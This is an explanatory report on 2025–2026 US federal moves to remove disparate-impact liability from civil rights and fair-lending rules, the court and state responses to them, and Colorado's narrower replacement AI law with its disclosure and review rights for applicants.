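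Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). That December, the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). These changes matter because enforcement depended on the agencies after the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that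 private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

People can still bring disparate-impact claims over jobs and housing. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency can stop enforcing that provision but cannot repeal it, and job applicants can still sue, as some have sued Workday. The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026).

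Lending rules changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau also restricted special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach groups with poor access to loans. The National Consumer Law Center says the change practically ends these programmes at for-profit lenders. Those lenders could also lose one way to learn how people they usually refuse would repay. Mondaq advises lenders to keep checking for disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still prohibit it. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not car loans or credit cards, so protection against disparate impact in those products now depends mainly on the states.

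Opponents have challenged the rule in court in Washington, D.C. and Massachusetts. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The law center represents them.

States are taking different approaches. Fourteen attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

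The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes its requirements. Developers must tell their customers the categories of training data they used and any known limitations. When a system contributes to denying someone a job, a loan or medical care, the organization using it must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can also request the personal data the system used, have factual errors corrected and ask for a human review. These rights could help an applicant whose file wrongly lists a loan default. They offer little to an applicant whose file is accurate but sparse, or whose group the system misjudges, because individual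 applicants can't see the system's error rates.
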